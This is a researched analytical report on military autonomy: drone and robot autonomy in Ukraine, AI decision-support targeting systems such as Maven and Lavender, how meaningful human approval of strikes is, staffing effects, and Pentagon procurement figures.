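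OODA Loop's *The robots are coming* (2024) describes a run in which a Ukrainian named Sherstyuk supervised five drones. Two reconnaissance drones went first, planning their own routes around obstacles he had put on the map. Two bombers followed and found their targets. Sherstyuk approved the attack, then phoned his son while the drones carried it out. The fifth drone checked the damage. Software made many small decisions about routes and timing, but Sherstyuk decided whether to strike.

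Frontline personnel told Kostiuk and colleagues that they have doubts about larger swarms. The drones have to keep communicating despite enemy jamming, the network becomes congested as more join, and each drone costs more. Kostiuk and colleagues say both armies have experimented with swarms, but describe Ukraine's experiments in far more detail.

### Weapons that have fired by themselves for decades

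Outside Ukraine, navies have let machines open fire since long before quadcopters used neural networks. The American Phalanx, one of the close-in guns that protect ships from missiles, entered service in 1980. A land version protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Israel's Trophy system protects tanks by firing at approaching rockets faster than the crew could react.

These weapons cause little controversy, mainly because people are too slow to do what they do. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. The weapons also fire at fast objects that few other things resemble, in a small area around whatever they protect, and the crew can switch them off when friendly aircraft are near.

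Automated air-defence systems still make mistakes. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed the two men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile. The battery's crew made the final decision to fire, but they had little time and little reason to doubt the classification.

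Defence against drones may also become more automated, since the targets are again machines. The Kyiv Independent reports that most Ukrainian interceptors still depend on a pilot. But Bondar expects software to do better than people in the chase, because it reacts faster when a Russian drone manoeuvres.

Mines, which the ICRC also counts as autonomous weapons, are older still, but nobody cites them as evidence of a robot revolution.

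### Why outsiders can seldom tell

Video of an attack usually shows a drone flying into something, and it looks much the same whether a pilot or software is steering. Someone may have chosen the target minutes earlier in a bunker that no camera recorded. Anyone watching the other drone's livestream of Lipa's attack would have seen a quadcopter hit a wall, but not the navigator checking the map.

Wrecks can show more, but only about what a drone was able to do. Russian engineers who took apart a damaged Bumblebee could examine its chips and motherboard, but could not have learned from them whether a person had approved its last target. The explosion often destroys the memory, and Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop the enemy from copying it. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone without a data link may also leave no operator log or video feed. An investigator would need the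 unit's records, which armies rarely share during a war.

Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate because they compete for contracts and investors. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. She recalls in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukrainian soldiers told her they were far from the killer robots they read about.

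Armies have reasons not to disclose all they know about attacks made without a human deciding. Ukraine depends on foreign support and bars AI from making the final attack decision, although Tom's Hardware reports talks with companies about relaxing the ban. A unit that broke the rule would be unlikely to admit it. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. He may well be right, but an officer in his position could not easily have said otherwise.

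Ukraine's official count would also miss some attacks, because its reward system, ePoints, depends on video. A strike by a drone that sends back no picture would not be counted unless a second drone filmed it. This gives units a reason to avoid such attacks.

### Is it less than 1%?

The most quoted estimate comes from the head of Ark Robotics, a Ukrainian company, who uses the pseudonym Achi. Bidochko cites him as estimating that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. The estimate appeared in Business Insider's *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped* (2025). Briefly, a site that summarises news articles, reports that he put real autonomous use at the front at under 1%. He said armed forces want complete reliability, which AI cannot yet offer, but he gave no count to support the percentage.

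Achi knows the subject, since more than 20 Ukrainian brigades use his company's robots. He is also developing software that would let thousands of drones and robots work together with little human involvement, so he has a commercial reason to say that existing products fall short. But he concedes that his own system isn't fully autonomous either, which sellers rarely volunteer.

His estimate covers systems, which could include a supply robot that drives itself, rather than attacks. If 1% of Ukraine's confirmed drone hits in 2025 had been autonomous, software would have chosen about 8,200 targets, or 22 a day. The public record contains nothing close to that. CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in early 2025, and at the end of that year the New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission. The only detailed disclosure since then was about ten drones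 in a test that was already about two years old.

Some autonomous attacks have probably gone unreported, because they are hard to detect. But 8,200 a year would involve many crews, and soldiers in this war often talk to reporters and post videos, so the share of drone attacks in which software chose the target is probably well below 1%. If "autonomous" includes terminal guidance, though, 1% is probably too low, because NORDA's 50,000 modules alone would equip 2.5% of two million drones.

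## How much of the work of choosing targets has software taken over?

Software seldom chooses a target without human approval, but it now does much of the work before that approval. American and Israeli officers use decision-support systems to search images and intelligence reports for possible targets, and the American system also proposes weapons for striking them. Officially, a person still approves every strike in both militaries. How much this restrains them depends on how closely that person examines each proposed strike and how many other people the work still requires.

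### The steps before a strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University, describes the steps that American soldiers practise for attacking targets. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Analysts then examine the damage.

The US military's main software for choosing targets is the Maven Smart System, built largely by the company Palantir. The table shows how Maven and its users divide the work, according to public accounts.

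| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images and reports | Combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources on one map | Decide where to point the sensors |
| Identifying targets | Labels possible targets in the images | Check the labels |
| Ranking | Reportedly ranks targets by importance | Set priorities and choose |
| Legal review | No role that public accounts describe | Judge whether the strike is lawful |
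| Matching a weapon | Proposes and ranks the weapons available | Pick one |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse |
| Checking the damage | Helps analyse the results | Judge whether to strike again |

Maven Smart System puts a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite or drone picture, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The user selects the target, compares nearby aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says staff then spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

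When a commander approves every target, the software's decision share is zero. But the commander sees only what the software and the analysts pass on, and people can't realistically check what the software ignored. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, reviewing them in a day would take about 31,000 analysts. No army ever employed that many for the job, and a lot of drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched. So some of what Maven does is work that nobody did before.

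### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, Israel has used two systems that became the centre of a dispute over human approval. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects that may have a military use, and Lavender holds information about people.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, reported the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to a Guardian article reposted by Ednews, four of them said that the Lavender software had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants at one stage early in the war. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

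Longreads (2024) quotes the allegation that officers mainly used those seconds to check that the target was male. The army reportedly didn't require them to find out why Lavender had marked him or to examine the underlying intelligence. The Conversation describes a third system, "Where's Daddy?", which allegedly alerted the military when a marked man came home, often to his family.

Checking a list of 37,000 names in one eight-hour day would take 26 officers at 20 seconds a name, or more than 4,600 at an hour a name. The officer's account suggests that the number of targets did not force him to hurry, since checking 50 at 20 seconds each takes only about 17 minutes. He may have had other duties, or his superiors may not have wanted a longer check.

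The Israeli military denies that either system selects targets. IDF (2024), an official statement updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the statement, military rules require an analyst to examine each proposed target independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

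The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the military mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did early in the war. The rules could require independent examination even if some officers skipped it. But the accounts do contradict each other on what Lavender is, since the IDF told the Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict who is one.

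The Israeli military described the Gospel less cautiously in 2023 than it does now. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military claimed to be using artificial intelligence to select many targets in real time. Israeli forces had already struck more than 22,000 targets by then. The military now says that the Gospel only suggests where an analyst should look. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

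Outsiders still cannot check how long reviews usually took, how many people on the list the military attacked, or how often Lavender was wrong. The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, lists a 10% error rate among the disputed figures. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who were wrongly marked. Records of who opened each file, and for how long, could answer much of this, but Israel has not published any.

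### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. The most detailed account of Maven's role comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Washington Post. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays their claim that Maven and Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, generated hundreds of possible targets during planning, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets.

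Officials have confirmed much less. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* quotes a military spokesman saying only that artificial intelligence "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

None of these accounts gives the share of targets that software found before people did. American planners had presumably known about many Iranian bases for years, so Maven may have mostly updated and ranked an existing list.

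Figures from the 2003 invasion of Iraq cast doubt on CSIS's claim that the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003) lists nearly 19,900 aim points struck in 30 days, or about 660 a day. One target may contain several aim points, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Still, NDTV reported that the admiral in charge of the Iran campaign said only that it had doubled the scale of the opening attack on Iraq.

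The pace left little time for each decision. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although several commanders presumably shared the approvals and had seen many of the targets beforehand. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month, and that former officials think the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up.

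A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American missile had probably hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* cites sources who claim that the strike relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, but nobody who handled the target stopped the strike. Public accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the target.

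### Can 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The most quoted evidence that software reduces targeting staff comes from Probasco's study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell, widely considered the most efficient in American military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

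Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The study examined how the military developed the software. It doesn't define "performance" or give a source for the two staff numbers, so readers can't tell whether the 20 people matched the older cell's speed, its accuracy or the number of targets it handled.

The 2,000 people were probably the staff of the entire air operations centre, not of one cell. The U.S. Air Force counted 1,966 people at the centre on 21 March 2003. They ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 flights, including thousands for refuelling and transport. In 30 days, aircraft flew only 156 missions against the most urgent targets and 686 against other mobile or important ones, or about 28 a day altogether. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* explains that the cell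 needed to work with other planners at the centre before any attack could go ahead. But most of the 1,966 must have spent most of their time on other work.

The figure of 20 probably leaves people out as well. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and Probasco's team saw company engineers working beside the soldiers during exercises. The soldiers were also firing at practice targets.

As another rough check, Cukor's estimate implies that a staff of 2,000 would shrink to 60 if software took over all the data gathering and people kept doing all the analysis. Getting down to 20 would require software to do two thirds of the analysis too. Maven probably saves a great deal of labour, but the evidence doesn't establish a hundredfold reduction.

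Money.bg applies the comparison to the war with Iran, suggesting that 20 people did the work of 2,000 analysts there. But neither the Pentagon nor the press accounts of the war give the number of people who worked on targets.

### When does approval become a formality?

Approval is a formality if the person would have approved a bad target as readily as a good one. The proportion of targets that an officer refuses doesn't show whether that is the case. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and two officers each refuse ten, a refusal rate of 1%. The first chooses his ten at random, so on average he catches one wrong target. The second studies the files, and all ten of the targets he refuses are wrong.

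An army could test its officers by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the list without telling them, then counting how many they approve. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, recommends a similar exercise for training, in which software gives officers plausible but flawed advice. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such a test of the people who approved strikes in Gaza or Iran.

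Laboratory research shows that people defer to machines. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which volunteers performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it. The volunteers were not trained targeting officers and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may differ in war. But the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 made a similar mistake in trusting its computer.

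Soldiers don't always defer to software. Probasco reports that during the development of Maven, operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. Australian gunners let a computer calculate how to aim, but someone must check the result by hand against maps before they fire. That check is useful because it doesn't depend on the computer, whereas an analyst who sees only the software's summary of a target has nothing to compare it with.

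Officers may also have little time to check what software recommends. The Cove describes a scene in which an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software. His legal adviser has 30 of those seconds, and neither has met the people who compiled the intelligence. The article still ends by reminding officers that they "can say no."

Officers' power to refuse an attack arguably matters even if they almost never use it. A planner who expects an officer to refuse an attack on a parliament may never propose one. An officer who has approved 10,000 air-defence sites without much thought might still refuse to bomb his own capital. People in the chain of command can also disclose what happened afterwards. The public knows about the alleged 20-second reviews only because six officers described Lavender to a journalist.

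An officer can refuse an unlawful order only if he recognises that it is unlawful. In Seoul in 2024, Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed a flight of helicopters because nobody would explain its purpose. If a screen had shown him a plausible reason and a high confidence score, he might have let the helicopters through.

### Fewer people who could refuse

Cutting the number of people who work on targeting makes their refusal to follow orders a weaker restraint on a ruler, even if a human carefully approves every strike. If 5% of the 2,000 people in a targeting organisation would carry out any order, the ruler has 100 such people. That is far too few to run an organisation that needs 2,000, but more than enough to run one that needs 20. The ruler could then staff it entirely with people who would not refuse, including those who approve the strikes.

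Needing fewer people to carry out an unlawful order helps a ruler even if the ruler can't tell who is loyal. If each person independently has a 1% chance of exposing or blocking the order, the chance that nobody does so is 82% in a group of 20 and about one in 500 million in a group of 2,000. This exaggerates the protection from a large staff, since people copy their colleagues, a ruler can keep most of them ignorant of the plan, and many would be easy to replace. But the chance that someone refuses or warns others still falls steeply as the group shrinks.

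So far, armies may be using the software to strike more targets rather than to employ fewer people. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But the number of people needed to choose targets may be falling, and that matters more to a ruler planning a coup than the number employed. He would still need crews to carry out the strikes.

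According to Money.bg, a former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the Trump administration's reforms had reduced the staff responsible for preventing civilian casualties.

Software also makes the armed forces dependent on suppliers, who can refuse work or restrict how their products are used. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven. Google let its contract expire, and Palantir took over. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

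The military kept using Claude in the war. One person familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the government could use its legal powers to keep the technology if Anthropic tried to cut off access. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, said the department had depended on a single AI supplier and would never do so again.

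## Do drones and robots reduce the number of people an army needs?

Neither Ukraine nor Russia has cut its army as it added drones and robots. Russia raised its authorised strength four times in 2026, and some Ukrainian commanders say they barely have enough soldiers to hold their part of the front. But troop totals alone don't show whether the machines reduce the number of people needed, because an army at war sets its size partly in response to its enemy. Without drones, Ukraine might have needed many more people to defend the same line. It therefore also helps to know how many people it takes to run each machine, and what would have to change for that number to fall.

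### Two armies that have not shrunk

Ukraine's military has about 1 million people, according to official figures cited in the National Herald's *Ukraine grapples with troop shortage as war enters 5th year*, but only a fraction of them are at the front. *Putin signs latest decree increasing Russian military staff* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Russia's armed forces have 2,441,630 authorized posts, including 1,550,500 for service members. The September decree that set this total added about 15,500 posts to the July figure.

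An army's authorised size can grow while its actual number of soldiers falls. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Military Recruitment Plummets 10% in August Despite Record Payouts* (2026) reports, citing Western intelligence, that Russian casualties exceed recruitment by 6,000 people a month. If that is right, Russia's army may be shrinking, but only because it loses soldiers faster than it replaces them.

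Russia and Ukraine each have a separate branch for drones and robots, called the Unmanned Systems Forces. The figures for Russia's branch come from Ukrainian commanders. Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's branch, said that Russia's grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May and would reach its target of 168,000 by the end of the year (Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, 2026). *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (Terajima, 2026) gives a slightly lower target from Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief. Brovdi's figures imply growth of 7,000 people a month, which would be just enough to reach either target on time.

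| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Whole force | About 1 million | 1,550,500 authorised service members |
| Drone branch | Roughly 20,000–25,000 | 114,000 in May 2026 |
| Growth planned | At least one more brigade | 165,500–168,000 by the end of 2026 |

Some of the growth in Russia's drone forces is probably relabelling of existing units. Two of the brigades listed in Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) grew out of existing regiments. UNN's *Russia plans to double the number of drone units* (2026) explains that Russian drone operators used to have no military speciality, so local commanders could send them into assaults as ordinary infantry. The Unmanned Systems Forces now recruit students with a promise that nobody will transfer them to the assault infantry, so they compete for the same young men as the infantry, which is short of them.

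The estimate for Ukraine's branch is based on its share of the armed forces. The BBC put that share at 2%, according to *In one year of existence, USF took out more than 350,000 enemy* (2026), while a June 2026 Radio Svoboda headline put it at 2.5%. The branch is also growing. Stanovych (2026), citing unofficial sources, reports in *Second drone brigade in two months* that Ukraine is recruiting for a new drone brigade, the 446th.

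Many more Ukrainians fly drones outside the branch. Syrskyi says in *About 60% of damage on front line is caused by drones* that every line battalion has a drone company and every brigade has a drone battalion.

### A fiftieth of the army and a third of the hits

Brovdi claims that his branch accounted for a third of Russian casualties and a third of targets hit in its first year. Radio Svoboda's headline put the branch's share of hits at 35%. If these figures are right, the branch scored 20 to 25 times as many hits per person as the rest of the armed forces.

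The branch's share of the damage doesn't show that Ukraine could fight without most of its other soldiers. The rest of the army includes cooks, mechanics, medics and air-defence crews, whose work isn't counted in hits on Russian targets, and infantry, without whom the drones would find fewer targets. Some of the branch's apparent success may also come from reorganisation. Syrskyi says its share of the damage rose from 4% to 33% after the summer of 2025, when Brovdi took command of a new grouping of 12 units. If those units were already among the best, putting them together would have raised the branch's share even without any extra missions.

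Each hit took something like 20 to 25 days of one person's work, based on the branch's own totals. It reported 1.65 million missions and 350,000 targets in 358 days, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *USF units destroy over 100,000 Russian servicemen in year* (2026). That is nearly five missions per target and about 4,600 missions a day, or one a day for every four or five people in the branch. The branch was probably smaller at the start of that year, so the true labour per hit may be lower.

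### How many people one machine takes

Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. This is consistent with the FPV attack described earlier, which involved five people, and with Russia's Rubicon, whose teams of three or four have additional support staff.

Ground-robot crews are less well documented, but the robots' operating hours suggest a minimum crew size. One Ukrainian soldier told the Lowy Institute that his unit used a single Termit robot for 18 sorties in a month, during which it moved for 88.5 hours. That is almost five hours per sortie, and somebody has to watch the video the whole time. Other people load, charge and repair the robot, so a unit probably needs at least two or three people per working robot.

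If each of the roughly 31,400 ground-robot missions that Ukraine counted in October took about 4.9 hours of steering, operators would have spent about 154,000 hours steering in total. Around 640 people working eight hours a day, every day of the month, could do that. The real number of operators must be several times higher, because hundreds of units keep their own crews, and those crews spend much of their time waiting. Even so, operators are such a small part of an army of a million that replacing all of them with software would hardly change its size.

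Large American drones take many people to operate. The US Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one Predator or Reaper in the air over an area at all times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, and about 260 for the high-flying Global Hawk, including some 160 image analysts. On each of these patrols, crews work in shifts and several aircraft take turns. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for* (2015) breaks down the jobs for one 24-hour patrol with four aircraft.

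| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Video and signals analysis | 42 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| **Total** | **212** |

Only 28 of the patrol's 212 people fly the aircraft or point its cameras, so the patrol would still need 184 people if software took over all of that work. The Air Force needs the analysts because the aircraft can film for 24 hours a day, which gives the Air Force much more video to study than it had before. Part of the staff is therefore doing new work. The software that now sorts images for targeting officers could reduce the staff without making the aircraft more autonomous.

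The American drone workforce grew along with the fleet. Hoagland (2013), in *Manning the Next Unmanned Air Force*, counts about 50 drone pilots in the late 1990s and more than 1,300 by 2013. Each patrol then had eight crews, and the Air Force wanted ten because crews were overworked. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a later plan for 75 more Reapers included 3,000 more airmen, or 40 per new aircraft.

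### Can one person run many machines?

Bidochko notes that in Ukraine, each additional drone generally still needs another operator. Steering by video takes a person's full attention, and an FPV pilot's goggles show only one camera's view. A ground robot may end up in a crater if its operator looks away for a minute.

Software can free the operator for part of a robot's trip, but the number of robots one operator can handle depends on how often several need help at once. If each robot needs a person for 10% of its journey, ten robots would fill one operator's time exactly, provided that no two needed help at once. But if their problems arose independently, two or more would need help at the same time about 26% of the time, and at least one would have to wait, perhaps on an open road. Problems in battle also tend to come together, since a jammer can affect every robot in the area. A safe number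 would therefore be well below ten robots per operator.

Cargo flights suit group control better because the difficult part is short. In November 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans each drone's route and keeps the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only for the last few minutes, according to UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* (2026). Because the drones leave at intervals, they should also reach those last few minutes at intervals.

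The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, doubled the amount of cargo it delivered in a month with this system, according to a ministry announcement reported by LB.ua. This is the best evidence so far that one-to-many control saves labour in ordinary work, but it covers only one unit and comes from the ministry promoting the technology. The announcement doesn't give the number of operators or drones before and after, so extra drones could explain some of the increase.

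Attack drones are at an earlier stage. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets FPV drones fly to an area by themselves and circle there until the operator picks their targets. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that it worked well against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for crews launching drones one at a time. Swarmer, whose software usually controls three to eight drones, says it has tested groups of 25. The Russian state corporation Rostec claims one operator controlled up to ten attack drones in its tests, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026).

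Ukrainian officials are cautious about drone swarms. In May 2026 the director of the defence ministry's AI centre said that swarms were still being tested, and the deputy commander-in-chief called the projects "not yet large-scale", though he thought mass use was possible in the coming years. blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) also quotes the head of The Fourth Law, which makes guidance modules, calling swarms "completely overrated". He has a commercial reason to play swarms down because he sells a different kind of autonomy, but the officials don't.

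### Why mechanics set the floor

Even if one person can control many robots at once, that reduces only the number of operators. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots in use and one maintainer for every five, or 200 maintainers. If each operator controls *k* robots, the army needs 1,000/*k* + 200 people.

| Invented example: robots per operator | Operators | Maintainers | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
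| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| No operators at all | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Going from one robot per operator to ten saves 900 people. Going from ten to a hundred is much harder to engineer but saves only 90, and full autonomy would save ten more. The remaining 200 people are maintainers, so to go below that number, the army would need robots that break down less or that fewer people can repair. If each maintainer could look after 20 robots instead of five, the total at ten robots per operator would fall from 300 to 150, which is fewer than the 200 needed under full autonomy with five robots per maintainer.

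An army could also avoid repairs by treating robots as disposable, but people would still have to build the replacements and bring them to the front. One commander near Kupiansk reported that robots there last only three or four missions, which may leave little to repair. An officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five, so a unit there would use five robots per delivery on average. Replacing robots instead of repairing them shifts work from mechanics to factory staff, who also count among the people needed.

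The example leaves out shifts, loaders, analysts and commanders, so real totals would be higher. It also assumes the number of robots stays fixed. An army that learns to run ten robots with one operator may keep its 1,000 operators and buy 10,000 robots. It would then need 2,000 maintainers and employ 3,000 people in all, more than twice as many as it started with.

### Forecasts of replacing infantry

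Machines could reduce casualties, the number of people at the front or the number of people in the army, and forecasters often conflate the three. Imagine a brigade of 3,000 with 600 soldiers at the front and 400 casualties a year. Robots take over carrying supplies, and 150 carriers move to the rear to become operators and mechanics. The brigade still has 3,000 people, but only 450 are now at the front, and casualties fall by 30%, to 280 a year. It therefore needs 120 fewer replacements a year, so fewer people would have to serve in it over a long war.

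The Ukrainian General Staff's 2024 model, which Bidochko describes, estimated that systematic use of ground robots could reduce losses in the units they support by up to 30%. The model covers only casualties, so it doesn't predict that an army would need fewer people. It was made when robots were still rare, and Bidochko warns that it reflects Ukraine's particular war, with a static front and supply routes under constant drone surveillance. Checking the estimate would take casualty records from similar units with and without robots, and Ukraine keeps those records secret.

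Andriy Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps, argued that units that actively use ground robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026 and up to 80% fewer in the future, according to the Lowy Institute. KATC, an American television station, instead reports that robots could replace up to a third of forward infantry roles "soon", and Asia Times reports up to a third of soldiers along the front "eventually". In Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*, an adviser to Biletskyi presents 30% as a plan for the corps itself. A cut within the corps is very different from one along the whole front, because the corps claims to have half of the army's ground robots and the rest of the front could not copy it quickly.

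A fair test would compare how many infantry the corps used on similar stretches of front at the start and end of 2026, but nobody appears to have published those numbers. Robots have taken over a lot of carrying, so a 30% cut in infantry roles is plausible in some of the corps's units if those roles include soldiers who carry water and ammunition to the trenches on foot. But only about 2% of robot tasks in the corps's best-known brigade are combat, and the corps still relied on infantry to take villages in Operation Vivaldi. A 30% cut in soldiers who fight and hold positions looks very unlikely by the end of the year.

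Ukraine's pay and recruitment plans also suggest that it doesn't expect to need far fewer infantry soon. In June 2026 the government announced a plan to raise average frontline pay from $2,500–3,000 a month to about $7,000, and to fill 30–50% of infantry and assault posts with foreigners, according to Antena 3's *Cum își reformează Ucraina armata*. Ukraine is also continuing compulsory mobilisation.

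The 80% forecast has no date, so it can't be proved wrong. Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics, a Ukrainian company, estimated in Asia Times that replacing most frontline positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year. That is three to four times the minimum of 50,000 that President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered for 2026, though Trybushna's industry would gain from larger orders. The forecast would also require robots to do jobs they have so far done only in a few well-publicised operations.

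### Too few soldiers to begin with

Ukraine is adding robots largely because it can't find enough people. It has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, some of them wounded veterans or otherwise unable to serve. In March 2026 the defence minister said that about 2 million men were evading service and that around 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. A robot therefore often fills a post that was already empty, so Biletskyi's units could need 30% fewer infantry without discharging any soldiers.

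The Da Vinci Wolves, the battalion that doubled its deliveries with group control, is operating at about half strength, and its area has doubled, a deputy commander told National Herald. Drones probably make it possible for the same number of soldiers to cover twice the ground, but the battalion is still short of people. The deputy commander said the army would ideally need at least twice as many troops just to hold its present positions, and some of his soldiers have spent up to a year at the front with little chance of relief. He also said he was short of specialists who could operate the more complicated equipment, a shortage created by the use of these machines.

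Russia, with about 143 million people, has also struggled to recruit. It relies mainly on volunteers attracted by high pay, and their number is slowly falling. Ukraine's government expects Moscow to call up around 300,000 people by force in 2026 and as many again in 2027. Russia was planning to nearly double its drone branch over the same year.

Ageing populations could shrink armies regardless of what machines can do. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000, mainly because fewer young men were reaching conscription age. Its generals want robots and drones to cover the gap. If they succeed, South Korea will have a smaller army with more machines, but the army will be smaller mainly because of falling births.

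## What are armies buying, and what do their rules allow?

Governments have ordered many more drones and ground robots than their armies have received. A defence ministry may announce one number, sign contracts for a smaller one and receive fewer still, and its troops may use only some of what arrives. Press reports often quote the announced number as if the machines were already in service.

### Replicator's thousands

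The US Department of Defense launched its Replicator programme in August 2023, promising to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mostly drones cheap enough to lose in battle. Around the deadline, officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds, and MeriTalk reported that thousands more were on contract. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so outsiders can't calculate the exact shortfall. But if "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, then by the deadline the department had delivered less than half of what it promised.

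The Pentagon then moved Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body within Special Operations Command. DAWG tests companies' drones and the software that coordinates them.

### The 2027 request

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027. The increase of about 24,000% is misleading because the 2027 request puts spending from across the department under one heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance.

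A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). On that basis, the request roughly quadrupled. The breakdown in Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) suggests that even this probably overstates the growth.

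| Part of the 2027 request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Weapons against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying troops under attack ("contested logistics") | 13.5 |
| Software and systems that let machines work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |
| **Total** | **53.6** |

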